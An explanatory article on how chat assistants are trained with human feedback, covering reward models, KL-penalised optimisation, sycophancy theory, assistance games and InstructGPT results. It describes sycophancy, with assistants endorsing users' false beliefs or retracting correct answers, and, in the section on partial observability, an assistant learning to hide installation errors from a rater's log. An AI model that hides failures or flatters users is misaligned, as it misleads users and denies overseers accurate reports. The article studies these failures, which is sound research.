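# Training language models to collaborate with users: methods, benefits and risks

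## What language models are trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a model to predict text, then train it further, in several stages, to reply in ways that people find useful. The later stages mostly depend on a reward, a number that represents how good a reply is. The reward can come from a paid rater, a test program or the person who asked the question, and the choice of source affects how the finished assistant behaves.

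### Predicting the next token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. For a document of T tokens, developers maximise

$$\log p(s_1,\dots,s_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}),$$

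the sum of the log probabilities of each token given those before it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through the example "The quick brown fox jumps over". Given the first four words, the model should put as much probability as possible on "jumps"; given the first five, on "over". Multiplying the probabilities would rank models in the same order, but over a long document the product becomes minute, and logarithms turn it into a sum of manageable numbers. A model that gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.7 for that token, and one that gives it 0.01 scores −4.6.

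Nothing in this sum refers to a question or to a person who wants an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?" That is an excellent prediction if the text is a page of quiz questions. The model may well have learned the fact, and a different opening ("The capital of France is") would probably elicit it, but the question alone does not reliably do so. Even when the model does produce the fact, it is not trained to stop there. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

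Predicting text accurately can also conflict with telling the truth. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of human text has to represent that belief, but an assistant should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### From demonstrations to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI trained a model named InstructGPT to close this gap, and raters strongly preferred its outputs to those of the original GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for the first ChatGPT later that year, so InstructGPT is a good guide to the stages of training.

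About 40 contractors began by writing good replies to some 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning on such demonstrations keeps the next-token objective, but each document is now a prompt followed by a good reply. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the training loss so that the model learns to produce replies rather than predict prompts.

Demonstrations are expensive, and they are poorly suited to teaching qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity, for which there is no single correct reply for a model to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). People find it much easier to compare two replies than to write the ideal one, so OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. These comparisons, called preference data, show only that a person preferred one reply to another, and Lambert notes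 that both may be wrong.

A reward model turns these records into a score for any reply. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts tokens and put in its place one that outputs a single number, *r*. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100.

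A 73% preference for A can arise when every rater leans mildly towards A, or when 73 in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. The formula gives both cases the same score because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it assumes that all raters share the same preferences. Real raters differ a good deal. OpenAI's agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the matching figure is a coincidence). Some researchers now build reward models that use information about the individual rater, and they must choose whether the score should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or one person's, a choice that the standard formula hides.

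Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant itself. The model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of replies that score well. Left unchecked, this process drifts towards odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model's distribution over replies before the reward training starts. (For InstructGPT that meant the model already fine-tuned on demonstrations.) The objective for a prompt *x* and reply *y* is

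$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the log of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the replies the model now writes.

β sets the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes towards high-scoring replies, and a smaller β means more pressure. The exact solution multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly between two replies, and one of them scores a point higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, which is also how often raters prefer it. With β at 0.2, it gives that reply more than 99% of the time, even though raters' preference for it is still 73%. Notation varies in the theoretical literature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*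 (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a larger β means more pressure.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution to express a reply's reward in terms of the log ratio of its new probability to its old one. Developers put that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

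Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, mostly generated by other models, along with about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 problems with checkable answers. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. The developers of the leading assistants have not released full details of their training, so outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgements they use. Outsiders who find a flaw in a current assistant's behaviour can therefore seldom trace it to a particular reward.

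### Where the reward comes from

Ratings from paid workers measure which reply looks better to someone following written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user meant. Raters also seldom find out whether the advice worked. Their own leanings affect the scores too, and Lambert says these include preferences for long replies, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Having the prompt's author rate the replies would settle what the user meant, but it might strengthen the preference for agreement, and Lambert treats the question as open.

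Many developers replace some of this labour with an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies by how well they fit written criteria, as it interprets them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the usual yes-or-no verdict does not show which requirements a reply meets and which it fails. The paper proposes judging each item on a checklist separately. This helps with long instructions, but a checklist still omits any requirement its author forgot, and a judge can reject a valid answer, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns.

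A program can score answers to arithmetic or coding problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that such checks are hard to game when they measure exactly what the trainer wants, because flattery has no effect on a test suite. Often they measure only part of it, so a program that fails its public tests is wrong, but one that passes them may be wrong too. No such test exists for most of what makes a condolence letter good. Shapira and colleagues observe that if a correctness check rewards agreement with the user, the check is badly specified. A reward model that does the same, however, may accurately reflect what raters liked.

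Developers collect users' own reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by showing two replies side by side and asking the user to choose. The person judging the reply is the one who asked for it, so nobody else has to guess what they wanted. However, this feedback records only how satisfied users were when they read the reply. It leaves out users who don't respond and anything that happens later, such as a user discovering that a confident answer they approved was wrong. Developers have blamed regressions in deployed systems on giving too much weight to short-term signals, and the best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025.

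Rewards from raters, judges, programs and buttons are usually single-turn, meaning that they score one reply at a time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *COLLABLLM* that this discourages useful questions. For example, if a user wants an engaging article, a model gets credit immediately for drafting a conclusion, but the benefit of asking about the tone appears only when a later draft fits. They instead used a multi-turn reward, which scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes, including success at the task, the amount of text and how engaging the exchange was. Collecting many possible continuations of every conversation from people would cost too much, so they generated them with a user simulator, a language model instructed to play a user with a particular goal. An LLM judge supplied part of the score. This method can reward replies whose benefits come later, which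 a single-turn score misses, but errors by the simulator and the judge affect the reward. It also requires a goal that somebody can write down in advance, and it doesn't measure anything that happens after the conversation ends.

### Helpfulness and three ways of adapting to the user

Ouyang and colleagues define helpfulness as helping users solve their task, which includes following instructions and inferring what users intend. For example, if a tenant asks for a two-paragraph letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, a helpful assistant writes two paragraphs and asks when the fault began, since a date would make the letter stronger. They mainly measured helpfulness by how often labellers preferred a reply. This is an imperfect proxy, and much of the trouble with sycophancy arises when labellers prefer a reply that is less helpful.

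Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view or conduct because it is the user's, against the facts or sound judgement. For example, a user writes that he is sure antibiotics will clear up his flu, and the assistant agrees that a course should help, although antibiotics do not work on viruses. If the assistant would have said the same to someone who asked neutrally, its answer is a mistake rather than sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their measure. They use the term only for agreement with false beliefs, while other researchers also apply it to inflated praise or uncritical moral approval where no fact is at stake, so rates of sycophancy from different studies are often not comparable.

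Personalisation means adapting replies to a user based on information the system has or infers about them. For example, if a user mentioned last week that he is vegetarian and now asks what to cook tonight, the assistant might suggest a lentil curry. Personalisation is implicit when the system infers a trait from a cue such as a name or dialect, without being asked to.

Implicit personalisation can become stereotyping, which means treating a person according to what is believed about a group or typical of it. For example, two school-leavers might each tell a model that they like mathematics and want career ideas. The messages are identical except for the signatures, but the model suggests teaching to Emily and engineering to Michael. Each reply may look good to the person who receives it. A rater comparing two replies to Emily's message would not notice the problem either, because it only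 shows when her reply is compared with Michael's, and ordinary preference data never include that comparison.

Researchers need several kinds of evidence to find such faults and trace their causes. With a mathematical argument, they can establish what a given reward would produce under stated assumptions, but not whether real raters and models meet those assumptions. In a training experiment, they change only the reward and compare the resulting models, so they can attribute a difference to the reward for the models and tasks they tried. In an audit, they vary one feature of the input, such as the user's name, and compare the outputs. This can show that a finished model responds to the feature, but not which stage of training is responsible. To learn how an assistant's replies affect people's beliefs and choices, researchers have to run experiments with people, ideally assigning them at random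 to different assistants. Records of deployed assistants can show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but causes are harder to identify from them because developers tend to change many things at once and users choose what to ask.

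## Theory: what follows from rewarding approval

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model can either agree with him or correct him. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 62% of comparisons, perhaps because it sounds kinder. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that preference into a reward gap of about 0.5. Before reward training, the model agrees in 40% of its replies. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5k}$, where $k=1/\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. At a pressure of 2, the odds rise from 40:60 to about 109:60, so the model agrees 64% of the time. At a pressure of 5, it agrees 89% of the time, although the raters' preference is still 62%.

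Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. For any one prompt, reward training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,e^{kr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]},$$

where the covariance and the average both run over the replies that the base policy would write. Under the exact solution given earlier, the new rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{kr}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]$, and subtracting the old rate, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, leaves the formula above. The denominator is always positive. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to have the larger weights $e^{kr}$.

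The formula also gives the size of the change. The covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies, where $p$ is the rate of agreement before training. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1), or about 0.41. Dividing by the overall average weight of 1.69 gives a rise of 24 percentage points. With the same raters and the same pressure, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. Idealised reward training only reweights replies that the model already gives, so a model that almost never endorses a falsehood changes little.

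When the pressure is weak, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1+kr$, and the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, and they trace it back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create it, because a comparison between two agreeing replies reveals nothing about how raters value agreement. They therefore take all such mixed pairs, convert the probability that the agreeing reply wins into log-odds, and average:

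$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing reply preferred})}{P(\text{correcting reply preferred})}\right].$$

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, this mixed-pair bias equals the mean reward gap. If the preference is 62% in every pair, the bias is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

However, agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative average gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are subtle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then beats correction in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, because a 60% win rate contributes only 0.4 and a 1% win rate contributes −4.6. Weak pressure would make this model agree slightly less often. At a pressure of 1, however, training nearly eliminates the crude flattery and the subtle replies gain on the corrections, so a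 model that began with an even split ends up agreeing 57% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which weak pressure favours agreement but strong pressure favours the truth because a few corrections have very high scores. The average gap therefore does not reliably predict the effect of strong pressure.

The link between raters and reward also weakens if raters' preferences are inconsistent. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if the reward model's errors are small. When all the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a positive gap as long as the model's predictions are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average. Their analysis also assumes unlimited preference data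 and training that reaches the exact optimum, and no real system meets either condition.

Developers can select for higher reward without further training by drawing N replies from a model and returning the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. The change in agreement is then $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than the given reply. This change depends only on how the reward ranks the replies. If every agreeing reply outscored every correction, even slightly, best-of-N would return a correction only when all N draws were corrections. An agreement rate of 40% would then rise to 64% with two draws and 98% with eight. In practice, the scores of agreeing replies and corrections overlap, so agreement would rise more slowly.

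### Do raters have this bias?

A rater may favour agreement because it seems supportive, even when she knows the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found a preference for agreement in existing preference data after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may also share the user's misconception and pick the answer she believes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people who label replies to their own prompts will reward agreement more than independent labellers do, because someone who writes a false belief into a prompt usually holds it. The conjecture matters for deployed assistants because their thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

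Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases from shared working conditions, and the point applies equally to a shared preference for responses that agree with the rater.

The leaning towards validation is also uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of preference data (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment) and found that preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A preference for agreeing with users who are right adds nothing to the bias on prompts that contain a false belief, provided that the reward model can distinguish the two cases. The theorems treat each prompt separately,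 so they don't cover a reward model that learns to favour agreement on one kind of prompt and then favours it on another kind too.

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in reward between agreeing and accurate replies in three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

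This is decent evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about how common it is. The two instructions may have produced replies that differed in length, confidence or warmth as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this. One of their example prompts asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing false to correct. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models. Even at face value, the result means that correction had the higher average reward on most prompts.

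A theory of how reward training changes agreement also doesn't explain how much the model agreed with users before that training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several open models, and found that preference training added little or nothing to most scores. In Tülu 3, most of the increase on a test of factual sycophancy came from fine-tuning on demonstrations, and DPO then added 7.2 percentage points. In SmolLM3, a small open model, most of the increase came before fine-tuning on demonstrations, and preference training left the score unchanged. These results are compatible with the theorem, which allows a small change when the gap is small or the model's behaviour is already settled, but they count against treating raters' approval as the main source of sycophancy in every model.

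### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement by 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing reply cancels the effect, and the model in the first example goes back to agreeing 40% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive the general form of this penalty. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ as the average weights $e^{kr}$ of agreeing and correcting replies, it is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

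This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy did. It doesn't change the relative probabilities among correcting replies or among agreeing ones, so if training has taught the model to word its corrections more clearly, the model keeps that improvement.

The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 40% remains. It also requires the developer to know which training prompts contain a false belief, and to have a detector that recognises agreement. Users often imply a belief by how they frame a question, which makes soft agreement hard to distinguish from neutrality. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues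 also describe a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Papadatos and Freedman had already reported in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their minimal penalty, so nobody has yet shown that it keeps the other benefits of preference training in practice. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a more radical argument for training on what people reject instead of what they prefer, but offers no experiments. A rater who dislikes contradiction could also reject a correct reply.

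### Why rewarding one reply discourages questions

Single-turn rewards also discourage useful questions, as Wu and colleagues argued. The following example shows when this matters. Suppose a manager asks for a meeting summary, and there is a 60% chance that she wants a list of decisions (X) and a 40% chance that she wants an account of the discussion (Y). A summary of the kind she wants is worth 1. Asking her a question subtracts 0.1 for her time and attention, and repairing a wrong summary subtracts 0.3.

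When each reply is scored alone, answering with X immediately scores 0.6 on average, while asking a question scores 0 because it contains no summary. Over the whole conversation, asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, because the manager gets the right summary after one question, and answering with X scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If the odds are 90/10 instead, the model's guess is usually right and asking wastes the manager's time.

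| | Reply scored alone, 60/40 | Whole conversation, 60/40 | Whole conversation, 90/10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer with X | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Ask first | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the effort of repairing it exceeds the effort of asking and answering the question. With these numbers, the chance of a wrong guess has to be above one third. An assistant that asks about everything is therefore also badly trained, and a reward that gave points just for asking questions would produce one.

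The example assumes that the manager notices a wrong summary and stays to have it corrected. If she gives up instead, a wrong summary is worth nothing, so answering immediately is worth 0.60 and asking is worth 0.90. Even at 90/10, the two options would then be worth the same. But she might misunderstand the question or not yet know what she wants, which reduces the value of asking.

The score of 0 for a question is also an assumption. A rater can credit a good question for what it will lead to, and her instructions can require this. But in pairwise comparisons, if the people who want X prefer the finished list and the people who want Y prefer the question, the list still wins 60% of the time and the question gets the lower reward. A multi-turn reward such as COLLABLLM's avoids this problem.

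### Assistance games

Counting the later turns is only part of the solution, because the assistant also needs some representation of what it doesn't know. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but at the start only the person knows what that reward depends on. Fern and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under other names. The pair's joint objective is

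$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Only the person knows the goal, $\theta$. In the meeting example, $\theta$ is either X or Y, and the assistant initially gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Asking a question is useful because the answer changes these probabilities before the assistant commits to a summary. The assistant can also learn from the person's other actions, such as by watching her work or receiving a correction.

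*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in a version of Minecraft. The assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan it can't see. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block. The person's goal could be any of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas most earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer.

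An assistant trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF, placed most of its blocks incorrectly early in training and learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped a little, but they warned that this might give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible courses of action.

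The method needs a model of the person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions with five people. With this simulated builder, AssistanceZero placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human expert placed about 3% and saved around four actions. Real participants then built the same house alone and with each kind of assistant, in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as by removing similar blocks after a person broke a misplaced one.

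The experiment shows that an assistant trained under uncertainty about the goal can help people with a fairly complicated task. It doesn't show that the approach beats RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out of the comparison because they judged it too hard to apply in Minecraft. They only sketch a version for language models, in which messages are the actions, a user simulator has a written goal and an LLM judge decides whether the conversation achieved it. The goal in the experiment was also a fixed, exact house plan, while people who ask for help with a letter often work out what they want as they go.

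*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms for these games performed well in tests but had not been proven to learn optimal play. The paper proposes learning methods for a subclass of assistance games in which the players communicate. In general, finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable, even when both players want the same thing.

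### When raters see only part of the work

An assistance game removes the incentive to deceive because the reward depends on the user's real goal, whatever the user believes about the result. RLHF does not remove this incentive. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when raters can observe only part of a system's work, such as when an assistant reads web pages the user never opens.

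In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. Suppose the installation works half the time and success is worth 1. A failure with a visible error is worth −0.5, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because the user can't diagnose it. The assistant then averages 0.25 if it logs errors honestly and 0 if it hides them.

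When the log contains no message, however, the rater can't tell a hidden failure from an installation that the assistant never attempted, which is worth 0. If she thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, she values such a log at −0.2. Hiding errors therefore appears to her to average 0.4, and training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide them. If she thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, hiding errors would look worse to her than logging them honestly, and the incentive would disappear.

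A different problem arises when raters suspect that silence means the assistant did no work. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the assistant can choose to produce a long log that proves it did the work. Users would rather not have the log, but a suspicious rater will reward it anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of an hour-long meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss the next steps.

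They call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and define both by comparing the true value of what happened, $G$, with the value it appears to have, $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater's overestimation is $\max(0,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ and her underestimation is $\max(0,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and increases average overestimation relative to it. A policy shows overjustification if it reduces average underestimation relative to the best policy but is actually worse.

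Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal according to the ratings but not in fact with one that is truly optimal but does not get the highest ratings. Compared with the second, the first must show at least one of the two faults. The result applies to DPO as well as ordinary RLHF.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that raters don't know how the policy tends to behave, and that they choose, with some noise, according to what they believe happened. The problem would disappear if raters were perfectly rational and knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors, because they would then value the silent log correctly. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

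A more practical remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the raters could see and what they would have inferred from it. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four small test cases. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck, according to the paper. Collecting more ratings can't remove one limit of this correction. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings can't show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

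Longer conversations help only if the fault becomes apparent during one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem in their sketch of a coding assistant by using tests the user can't see, so the assistant gains nothing from code that merely looks right to the user.

### One reward for many users

Raters' judgements also depend on factors missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, her mood or the instructions she was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these factors "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

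Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from the students' own feedback. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students come from richer families and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 3.2 units per student. But students prefer the reply without it in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor replies that leave it out.

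Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of replies chosen uniformly at random. Under this rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in an election.

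When people's disagreements act like random noise of the same kind for every reply, the ranking matches a ranking by average benefit. It goes wrong when a minority cares far more than the majority, because comparisons record which reply a person preferred but not by how much. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, mentioning the grant would leave students 0.4 units worse off on average. But the comparisons would be identical to those in the first case, so no algorithm could use them to distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone are not always enough to recover average benefit.

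Developers can detect the disagreement with distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to give each reply a range of scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on HH-RLHF, which mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. For 25% of these prompts, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher. One version of their method, which scored each reply by the pessimistic end of its range, reduced this to 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The method can reveal that people disagree about a reply, but it can't identify what each person wants.

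A natural next step is to give the model some information about the user. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and each wants either answer A or answer B. Of these, 250 write in a way that suggests they belong to a particular group, and 150 of the 250 want B. Among the other 750, 600 want A. A model that gives everyone A satisfies 700 people. One that gives B to the 250 and A to everyone else satisfies 750, so a reward for average satisfaction favours sorting people by the group their writing suggests.

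The change helps 150 people in the group and harms 100, who wanted A and would have received it if they had written differently. This is stereotyping as defined earlier, and it arises without prejudice, from accurate feedback and an informative cue. Satisfaction rises even within the group, from 40% to 60%, so a developer who checked only group averages would see an improvement.

Reward training can then exaggerate the difference. Because the cue appears in the prompt, the reward model can learn that people who write this way prefer B 60% of the time, and score B about 0.4 higher for them. If the language model gave them B half the time before training, then with a pressure of 5 it gives them B 88% of the time afterwards. The mathematics is the same as for agreement with false beliefs, except that a group's majority preference replaces the raters' bias.

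Asking people what they want would avoid the guess, but rewarding the whole conversation doesn't necessarily lead to equal treatment. With the penalties from the meeting example, the split within the group is 60/40, so asking has an expected reward of 0.90 and guessing 0.88. For everyone else the split is 80/20, and answering immediately has an expected reward of 0.94. The best policy under this reward is therefore to ask the people with the cue what they want and answer the rest immediately. Nobody in the group gets a wrong answer because of the cue, but they all have to do a little extra work.

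A developer could also decide that a wrong answer caused by a group cue is worse than an ordinary wrong answer. In the single-answer version, sorting produces 150 gains and 100 losses, so it does more harm than good once each loss counts for more than one and a half gains. How much a loss should count depends on a judgement about fairness, so satisfaction data can't settle it. Reward models fitted to individual users could reduce the number of wrong guesses, but a new user has no history, so the model may have to rely on group averages.

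The example assumes that the people who asked the question also give the feedback. Paid raters instead have to imagine what the user would want, and they may rely on their own beliefs about the group. If they wrongly think most of its members want B, the reward will favour B even when most want A, and the model will learn a stereotype that lowers average satisfaction.

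## Training experiments: rewarding the reply that people prefer

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates on how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came mainly from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

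On new prompts, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, which helps an untuned model follow instructions, cut this to 71%. Contractors even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that tuning existing models was a better use of resources than training larger ones, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers.

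Those figures compare the full training method with no tuning. Contractors ranked a model trained only on demonstrations above GPT-3 but below InstructGPT, so the reward added to the gain from demonstrations. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had much the same preferences. This suggests that InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of particular individuals, though both groups came from the same suppliers.

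Truthfulness improved less consistently. When summarising a text or answering questions from it, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but the results section describes the improvement as small, though statistically significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

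InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. The model also hedged too much on simple questions, which they attributed to their instructions telling contractors to reward replies that acknowledged uncertainty.

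Reward training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning reversed most of these losses. The mixed model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the base policy worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

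### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters' preferences push models towards agreeing with users. It began by testing five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes changed their answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall in LLaMA 2. All five assistants had been trained partly with human feedback, but the test had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that feedback was the cause.

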